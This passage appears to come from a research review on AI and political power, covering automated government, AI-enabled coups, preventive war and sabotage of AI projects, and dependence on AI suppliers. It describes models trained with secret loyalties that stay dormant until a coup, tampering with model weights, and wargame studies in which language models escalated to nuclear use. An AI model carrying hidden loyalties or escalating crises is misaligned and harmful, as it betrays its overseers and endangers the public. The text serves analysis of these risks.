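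More than 400,000 people received such demands before the government conceded in court, in late 2019, that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later repaid or cancelled the debts. The courts could still reverse an automated decision, but it took about four years. The calculation was also easy to explain to a judge, whereas a decision by a model that used hundreds of details from each file would be much harder to challenge. But a system with a better grasp of context might have accounted for the fact that people's earnings vary.

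Robodebt resulted from officials' decisions, not from a loss of control over software. The officials had received legal advice that cast doubt on the method, and they went ahead anyway. More human involvement would not have helped much if the same people had been involved.

Whole agencies could become harder to change as well. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed up a shift from offices where staff use discretion towards systems that make decisions centrally. The central control that let a regulator correct every Tesla with one recall would also let one bad instruction affect every benefits claimant. Several agencies using the same underlying model might all make the same mistake. Nobody can punish the model, and the officials in charge may not have understood it. An agency that has let its caseworkers go also can't return to manual decisions within days of a court order.

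Voters set a government's broad goals and can comment on particular rules. Bullock and colleagues think AI could let officials consider the views of millions of people. But suppose a ministry receives two million comments on a new rule, many of them written by AI agents, and uses its own AI to summarise them. The minister would then know public opinion only through two layers of software, and could not easily tell whether either had distorted it.

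American federal agencies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023, according to Bullock and colleagues, and more than 1,700 in the inventory published in December 2024. Most uses in the 2023 list produced data, simplified it or helped a person decide, and none were agents that carried out varied and complex tasks on their own. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so these lists probably understate what agencies could now automate. But a count of uses is weak evidence of lost control, because it doesn't show how often officials overrule the software or whether they could do without it.

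In newer work, researchers still treat the outcome as open. In a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues compare decisions by human experts with decisions by AI. Both promise efficiency and good use of evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. In another chapter, Yardımcı argues that regulation, human oversight and teaching people about AI can help protect democratic institutions.

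AI could also help citizens monitor the state. Bullock and colleagues suggest tools that audit government data as it comes in, and personal agents that represent a citizen's interests. With such an agent, a Robodebt recipient could have found the error quickly, and thousands of recipients could have compared their cases. This would work best if the government had to release its records and the reasons for its decisions, and if citizens' agents came from a different company than the government's system.

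Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make matters worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing control could produce protests, new laws or major conflict well before AI runs the government.

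This is a good objection to the claim that loss of control is inevitable, but resistance might come late. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion. A ministry that works well while fewer and fewer people understand it also gives the public nothing definite to oppose, unlike a scandal such as Robodebt.

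Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. He separates the problem of governing efficiently from the problem of deciding whose interests come first. AI may help with efficiency, which would make the inexperience of randomly chosen legislators less of a problem, while the lottery would keep a narrow elite from filling every seat. But these legislators would depend on expert advice at least as much as elected ones do. If that advice came from the same AI systems, legislators chosen by lot would understand the effects of the laws they passed no better than elected ones.

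### Seizing power with obedient machines

A coup is deliberate, unlike the slow loss of understanding inside a ministry. It could also happen while workers still earned 60% of national income and paid most of the taxes. Coups have often failed because plotters needed the help of people who refused to give it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Members of the elite units assigned to the assault refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within days.

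*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, and identifies three risk factors. Leaders could deploy AI workers and soldiers that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that would behave normally until the coup. And a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, which might help them plan a takeover, find weaknesses in other forces' computers or develop weapons.

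A head of state might automate part of the army for good military reasons and arrange for the systems to take orders from their own office. Officers who would once have objected would no longer be in the chain of command. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later bought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders could take over automated forces through a cyberattack, and that a group outside government might build a new automated army.

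AI could help a dictator keep power as well as take it. Dictators usually need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and these supporters can demand favours or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a dictator would no longer need these supporters if AI that followed the dictator's commands could do their jobs.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and fear of punishment, none of which works on an AI agent. Agents might break the law or undermine the regime, and hackers might turn them against it. Automation would also leave the regime with more unemployed citizens with good reason to be angry. These risks are a serious problem for a ruler who hopes to govern through AI for decades, but they offer less protection against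 a coup, because plotters may need their AI systems to obey for only a few days.

No group has yet taken over a state in this way, so the case for this risk rests on reasoning about what soldiers and officials now prevent. The case is strongest for armed forces, where a small number of systems could do great harm quickly. A civilian office could often delay an illegal order from a president, which might give a court time to step in. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers would have to feed cities and run power stations. If that work still needed people, a general strike could make the country very hard to govern.

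Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards meant to replace some of the checks that human reluctance now provides. They say military and government AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also say independent auditors should look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and no single person should control access to the most capable models. Each measure takes time and lets more people see sensitive systems. A government that believes a rival is about to overtake it may be unwilling to accept the delay or the exposure.

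## How a race for advanced AI could lead states to sabotage or war

A government that fears a rival's AI might skip its own safeguards. It might also sabotage the rival's projects, or start a war while it still had a good chance of winning. Political scientists can explain how such conflict could happen even between governments that understand each other perfectly and would both prefer peace.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

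War kills people and destroys property, so two states could almost always do better by agreeing beforehand on a settlement that reflected their chances of winning. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that they sometimes fail to partly because each side has secrets and a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but revealing its war plans to convince Russia could have spoiled them. AI is also easy to keep secret. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not its algorithms.

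What Fearon calls a commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Sharing secrets would not solve this problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise restraint, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

Suppose states A and B dispute the income from a canal, worth 1 a year for the next ten years (the numbers here are invented). If they fight, the winner keeps all of it. B has a 50% chance of winning this year, but A is about to finish an AI system that will cut B's chance to 20% from next year on. A war now is worth 5 to B, minus the cost of the war to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most all of this year's income, worth 1. After that, B can expect only a share that matches its new chance of winning, or 0.2 a year for nine years.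 Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to B, and B gains by fighting if war costs it less than 2.2.

A could promise B half of the income for all ten years, which would leave both better off than a war. But next year A could demand 80%, and B would have only a 20% chance of winning a war if it refused. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

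Whether B fights depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift. If B's chance fell only to 40%, peace would be worth up to 4.6 to B, and it would fight only if war cost it less than 0.4. If B's chance instead fell towards 20% by five points a year, it would still be 45% next year. To keep B from fighting then, A would have to offer it 45% of the remaining nine years' income, or 4.05. Peace would then be worth up to 5.05 to B now, more than it could expect even from a war that cost nothing.

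Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general rule that war breaks out when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the two states would save by not fighting. In one version, war destroys a fraction *d* of what the states are fighting over, and both care almost as much about the future as about the present. The declining state then attacks if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning. If that chance rises by 30 percentage points, as in the example, the declining state attacks if war would destroy less than about 23% of the stake.

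The threshold of 2.2 also depends on who gets the savings from peace, and Fearon and Powell make opposite assumptions. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival would get from a war, after costs. With the numbers above, B would fight now if war cost it less than 4. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, so B would fight only if war cost the two sides less than 2.2 in total.

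The example assumes that both states know the odds, that one war settles the matter for ten years, and that B must choose between total war and doing nothing. It also leaves out allies, voters and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could push the cost of war far above any of these thresholds, but B might still have a less costly option. If sabotage delayed A's system by a year, B could bargain from strength for another year and gain up to 0.8, the difference between all of next year's income and a fifth of it. A government might well risk a cyberattack for that gain even if it would never risk a war.

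Fear of a growing rival contributed to the First World War. German leaders expected Russia to become much stronger, which would have let it press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks that nobody could have enforced such a promise and that it was not worth proposing. He claims that the shift in power made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. An AI race would probably also make an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, more dangerous.

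Superintelligence could make the commitment problem unusually severe, because other countries could not punish a state with a decisive advantage for breaking its promises. The LessWrong essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage, but it offers no calculation. One solution is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength in advance. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating territorial gains for this reason. Sharing AI technology might serve the same purpose, but only if it happened before the advantage became decisive.

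### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that states' temptation to sabotage each other's AI projects can keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side would be destroyed if it attacked the other.

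Some analysts argue that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate to everyone else. On this view, other powers would disable the project before it was complete, and a government that expects this has little reason to try.

A state could escalate in steps against a rival's AI projects. Spies would begin by reading developers' messages and watching their staff. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders could tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), and hackers could make chips fail more often. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that to missile strikes. At the highest level, it would attack many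 data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", the most worrying projects are those that would hand AI research over to AI entirely, a process the paper calls an intelligence recursion. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

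MAIM depends on states being able to find such projects and unable to protect their own. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They argue that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground could take three to five times as long and still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Work at RAND, an American research organisation, gives some support to this view. Miles Brundage cites its finding that leading AI companies were years from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

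Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would have to work to maintain the standoff. They suggest understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want states to make clear which actions would bring which response, and to build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, and expect it to give states a reason to accept such checks.

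### Could the threat work?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either power could carry out the threat. He and two RAND colleagues had argued in an earlier essay that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan relies less on missiles than this objection suggests, because it starts with cyberattacks. But a cyberattack that ruins one training run mostly just delays the victim. Stuxnet, the computer worm they give as a model, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An attacker would have to break in repeatedly, and after the first attack the victim would know to look for intrusions.

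States would also struggle to know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with no obvious threshold, and doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Anxious states might mistake a rival's ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. But if they waited until the rival had reached superintelligence, it could prevent the attack.

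Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer to this is inspection, which they argue states could demand by threatening sabotage. Inspectors would make mistakes less likely. But Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss a moratorium on AI development, partly because states have no way to verify one, and MAIM would work best if rivals had already agreed to much the same checks that a moratorium would need.

During the Cold War, each side could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, so neither had to strike early. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states are meant to act before the danger arrives, which Mazarr says inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. A state that waits for proof may act too late, so suspicion alone might trigger an attack.

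Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives attackers cover. A company whose run failed might blame its own engineers and try again, or blame a foreign government that had done nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But a state that revealed how it would gain access to a rival's systems would help the rival block the attack.

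Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, considers how to defend against attacks on AI. Some attacks would take so few resources that even a small chance of success could make them tempting. A defender can threaten to retaliate, but the threat is weak if the attacker expects nobody to prove who did it. Defences don't depend on such proof, but someone has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can target whichever weak point remains.

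Mazarr would rather make sabotage pointless. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities and prepare the rest of society for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, whatever course AI takes. Hardening AI facilities contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave data centres exposed. It protects a country from a nervous rival, but it would also protect a reckless project about to lose control of its AI. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest for people who fear loss of control more than war between great powers.

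Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Fearon's model suggests the same, since the most important promise is about how the winner would behave after the race.

### Crises that move faster than leaders can decide

A war could also start in haste, without any long-term shift in power. If attacking first greatly improves a state's odds, each side may strike because it fears the other is about to. Powell shows this is another form of the commitment problem. A state that waits gives its rival the advantage of striking first, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. European leaders in 1914 believed this advantage was large, and Fearon thinks this is why relatively few hostile moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

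Automated weapons could leave people less time to decide how to respond. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only AI could defend against an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles, because people react too slowly. Two automated forces might exchange fire before a president had heard of the first shot. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had only minutes to think, and a fully automated defence might have left him no time. This is one reason to keep people in control of such decisions.

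AI could also make leaders more cautious. In a paper for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon suggests that if both sides could break into each other's military computers, neither could be confident that a complex attack would work. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, hopes AGI could help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a move. She admits that an AI system's rare errors could drive escalation if officials trusted them and let them build up over several steps. That risk would depend largely on whether anyone had time to question the system's advice.

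*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Real leaders might be more careful, because their decisions could cause real casualties, but they would also be under more pressure.

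In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries that interacted over fourteen turns. In each simulation, copies of the same model ran all eight countries. All five models tested escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, though those models are now long out of date.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, mostly against each other but in a few cases against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced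 the violence but never gave in to their opponents. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily under a deadline.

Payne's figures are not a forecast of nuclear war. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and researchers would need to have people play by the same rules to tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the set-up. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A more realistic danger is that a leader with ten minutes to decide would rely on a model's advice. This makes the effect of the deadline worrying, because a model that gave sensible advice in unhurried tests might not do so in an emergency.

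### Would a race really be destabilising?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could see enough of it to form realistic expectations. Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He notes that the three leading AI companies each have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if others do, and that the time for outside testing of new models has shrunk from as long as several months to days or weeks.

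Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

Greater openness would reduce the risk that states go to war because they misjudge each other, but it would do little about the commitment problem, because there both sides already know the odds. In Powell's model, a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if AGI makes little difference to the balance of power, or if states find another way to reassure each other.

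Nuclear weapons may limit how far advanced AI could shift the balance of power. Fearon, whose work helped explain preventive war, argued in 2025 that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such forces, a state would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed almost everything at once. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons, and would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The other side could add decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory.

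If Fearon is right, the invented example exaggerates the danger for nuclear powers. Their losses from war would be far greater than the example's 2.2, and a rival's AI would do less to reduce their chances of keeping what they value most. Fearon is less reassuring about smaller stakes, where AI might help a state seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war over. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. States that feared for their nuclear forces might begin a costly and dangerous arms race to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could reveal the position of nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, though no state is known to be able to find them all.

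New technology also takes time to change an army. AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but Fearon points out that people would still have to build factories, organise production and train units to use it. Mazarr adds that AI will advance unevenly, so no country is likely to gain an absolute advantage in everything at once. Drone production supports their case. The United States has a world-leading AI industry, yet in December 2025 its defence department planned to buy only 300,000 drones by 2027. According to Ferguson, Ukraine expected to produce ten million in 2026 alone. But Ukraine shows that an army can adapt quickly when it has to. Its drone makers work directly with combat units and update their products within weeks.

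A state has less reason to attack if it can soon catch up. Downloadable models are already close behind the leading ones, and Brundage expects weak security at AI companies to keep other states close too, with their computing power as the main limit. Automated AI research could weaken this argument. If it made the leader's progress ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the old rate. Such a lead would matter soonest in cyberattacks and other software, which do not have to wait for new factories.

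Leaders' beliefs may matter more than any of this. Burdette and Demelash conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that warning politicians about the power of AI may therefore not make the world safer.

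Mazarr saw little sign that either government held such beliefs. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would only delay the technology China hoped to acquire. Past leaders have also held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked.

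Leaders who took the dangers of AI seriously might also see a reason to cooperate. RAND has described the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear that the other will, though both might be better off going slowly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that this dilemma can change when a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. If winning could be disastrous even for the winner, each country has its own reason to slow down. That depends on leaders believing in AI's dangers as firmly as in its military advantages.

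## How power could shift to leading countries and AI companies

Even if the race for advanced AI ends without sabotage or war, it might leave one country so productive that it needs little from other countries. That country would lose less by breaking international rules, while others might depend on it for the AI in their hospitals and banks. Some writers instead expect power to shift to the companies that build the models, and the events of 2026 allow a first test of that idea.

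### A leader with little need for trade

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument about rulers and workers to relations between states. Just as workers have leverage at home because the economy needs them, countries have a reason to keep common rules because they gain from trading with one another. The post argues that if AGI made one country overwhelmingly more productive, other countries would lose their comparative advantages. The leading country would then gain less from trading with them and have less interest in a rule-based order. The author describes the argument as fairly speculative.

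Comparative advantage is the theory, made famous by the economist David Ricardo in 1817, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gain depends on how much of one product each country gives up to make another. Suppose a worker in the leading country can make 100 computer programs or 20 engines a day, while a worker in a poorer country can make one program or one engine. To make an engine, the leader gives up five programs and the poorer country gives up one. If they trade at three programs per engine, the leader gives up two fewer programs for each engine it buys, and the poorer country gets three programs for a day's work instead of one.

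Now suppose that each country has 100 workers, and AI makes the leader's workers ten times better at both jobs. The leader still gives up five programs for each engine it makes, so it still gains from trade. If the poorer country sells it 100 engines a day, the leader saves 200 programs, as it did before. But that saving has fallen from 2% of the 10,000 programs it could make in a day to 0.2% of 100,000. The poorer country still gets 300 programs through trade and could make only 100 by itself.

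The theory therefore contradicts part of the argument in the LessWrong post, because a country that gets better at everything in the same proportion doesn't take away other countries' comparative advantage. But the rest of the argument still holds, because the leader now loses very little if trade stops.

Any price between one and five programs per engine leaves both countries better off than no trade, but the theory doesn't determine where in that range the price will settle, which leaves room for bargaining. A leader that hardly needs the engines could insist on 1.2 programs. The poorer country would then get 120 programs instead of 300, but would still be better off accepting than refusing. Even without threats, a country can lose when its partner improves at making what the country exports, as the economist Paul Samuelson showed in a 2004 article. If robots let the leader make 1,000 engines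 as easily as 1,000 programs, both countries would give up one program to make an engine, and neither would gain from trade.

Comparative advantage is even less of a guarantee for wages. A country can gain from trade as a whole while its programmers lose their jobs, unless the government shares out the gains. The simple theory also assumes a fixed number of workers. If a company could add robots that made an engine for the price of half a program, nobody would pay a person the price of three programs to make an engine. The main reason for optimism is that chips and electricity would still be scarce. As long as the leader had better uses for them than making engines, it would leave some work to other people.

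How far power could shift depends on the size of the lead. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. Even if the rest of the world exported everything it made to the United States, those goods would be worth only about 1% of American output. But a country can have more leverage than the value of its exports suggests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines are a tiny part of world trade, but the AI industry would struggle to expand without them. Such leverage lasts until the leader learns to make the product itself, which AI might help it do.

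History also gives reason to doubt that powerful countries support common rules because of trade. In 1950, American exports were only about 4% of national income, and the United States was far ahead of every other industrial economy. Yet it was building the post-war order, partly because it wanted allies against the Soviet Union. In 2025, when exports were more than twice as large a share of its income, it raised tariffs to their highest level in decades. Forethought therefore advises allies such as Japan and Britain to use America's need for help against China. That would work as long as the contest with China remained close.

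A leading country might also harm itself by abandoning international rules. The LessWrong post distinguishes maritime powers, which depend on trade, from continental powers, which try to be self-sufficient. *By Land or by Sea* (Paine, 2025) uses the same distinction to argue that Britain became dominant in the Napoleonic era by growing rich from trade and industry. Paine warns that the United States will probably fail against its rivals if it puts up barriers, threatens its neighbours and undermines global institutions. Her evidence comes from a world where trade was a main source of wealth, so it applies less to the extreme case of a country that produces nearly everything itself.

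Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more hopeful about the long run. They argue that writers who foresee permanent disaster underestimate how institutions have helped liberal societies get past crises predicted earlier. Their argument is more reassuring about life inside democracies than about relations between them, because a small country's citizens can't vote a large country's government out of office.

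### Depending on someone else's AI

Most countries already get their most capable AI from abroad. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models. Google's AI laboratory is based in London, but that gives the British government no say over who may use its models. Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, and that companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. These figures are rough because Epoch's data covered perhaps 10–20% of the total, and both countries have built a great deal since.

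A hospital in Lisbon that uses AI to summarise patient records might use an American company's model, running in another American company's data centre, on chips that Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. Suppliers can exploit this dependence. A chip embargo takes time to hurt because chips already delivered keep working for years, but a cloud company can close an account in minutes. The owner of a model can cut off access just as quickly, or it can raise the price, set conditions or give foreigners an older version. A government with authority over these companies can order any of these measures, or threaten them to win concessions on other issues, such as tariffs.

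In 2024 a French commission on AI warned of "a one-way dependence on other countries", according to Srivastava and Bullock. They also quote an Indian statement that India must have its own "sovereign AI", and note doubts about whether it can achieve this. Nvidia encourages such ambitions and considers its chips integral to them. A country that builds its own data centre with Nvidia's chips becomes less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but still needs Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

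A supplier that uses its power also gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* gives the example of US controls on advanced chips for China. Within a year of the United States tightening them, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls should have prevented. Few countries could do the same, because they lack China's huge market and domestic industry. A smaller country can instead download a model and run it on its own computers, and nobody can then take it away. But the best downloadable models are Chinese, so the country would depend on China for updates.

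Countries can also respond by becoming useful to the supplier. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy centre at Cambridge, describes how countries specialise within the AI supply chain. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in companies such as Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. But Isomorphic belongs to Google's parent company, so the investment may help British science more than it increases the country's independence.

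Some countries hope to get better terms by hosting data centres. The policy writer Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes research and career advice, that deals such as the Stargate project in Norway did not yet guarantee the host access to frontier models. He expected later deals to include such guarantees. A host could threaten to cut the power to a data centre, but it might then lose the investment and its access to the models.

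The American government has been organising some of these ties through an initiative called Pax Silica. WITA, an American trade association, published a piece describing it as an attempt to arrange the world's technology around chokepoints that the United States controls. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht thinks the arrangement could be better for allies than the present one, but warns that AI may move more revenue from economic activity that other countries can tax to American software companies. A government that lost tax revenue this way could become weaker at home even if its supplier never threatened it, because its own software companies would shrink and it would have less money to regulate the foreign ones.

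### Do companies hold the powers of states?

Political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection, argue in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that the main shift in power is from states to companies. They describe a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. They write that outside China, a handful of companies control what AI models can do, who can access them, and how and where people can use them. These companies also understand their models better than anyone else does. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore expected private businesses to determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

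Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that AI companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI, though without all the rights of states. They think rules that leave out the companies will fail because governments neither understand nor control AI. Suleyman had an interest in this conclusion, since it would give his own company, Inflection, a place at the summits. But they also call for binding regulation and describe voluntary pledges, including one Inflection had just signed, as no substitute for it.

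Srivastava and Bullock do not expect companies to replace states. They distinguish power through direct pressure, such as lobbying, from structural power, which comes from holding a position that others need. An AI company might influence a ministry's decisions without ever lobbying the minister, because the ministry would have trouble working without the company's model. They also describe a power over ideas, as when a company persuades people that constant surveillance of a neighbourhood is normal. None of this requires an army or a court, so people looking for companies that behave like states could easily overlook it.

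### What the June order to Anthropic required

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred the models, or gave any foreign person access to them. This applied anywhere in the world, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could legally have gone on using both models. Some reports said that the department had ordered Anthropic to withdraw them, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the government did not order a general shutdown.

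Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for everyone, saying it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5.

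On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of restoring the controls. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI.

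This is strong evidence that companies do not have sole control over who can use their models. One letter overrode Anthropic's decision, and an informal request could have a similar effect. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not ideal.

The legal basis was much less secure. The department regularly sends similar letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department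 may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic obeyed within hours, so users lost access long before a court could rule.

The government still depended on companies for information. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, it acted after another American company told senior officials about the bypass. The department didn't publish its letter or explain the threat, so outsiders had difficulty judging whether the danger justified the order. Just Security notes that some suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Without such a process, a government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked.

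### A "morally binding" commitment

Three months later, the same government relied on companies' promises when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to give their safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, and to have outsiders assess their controls. A committee of each company's board would review reports on the results.

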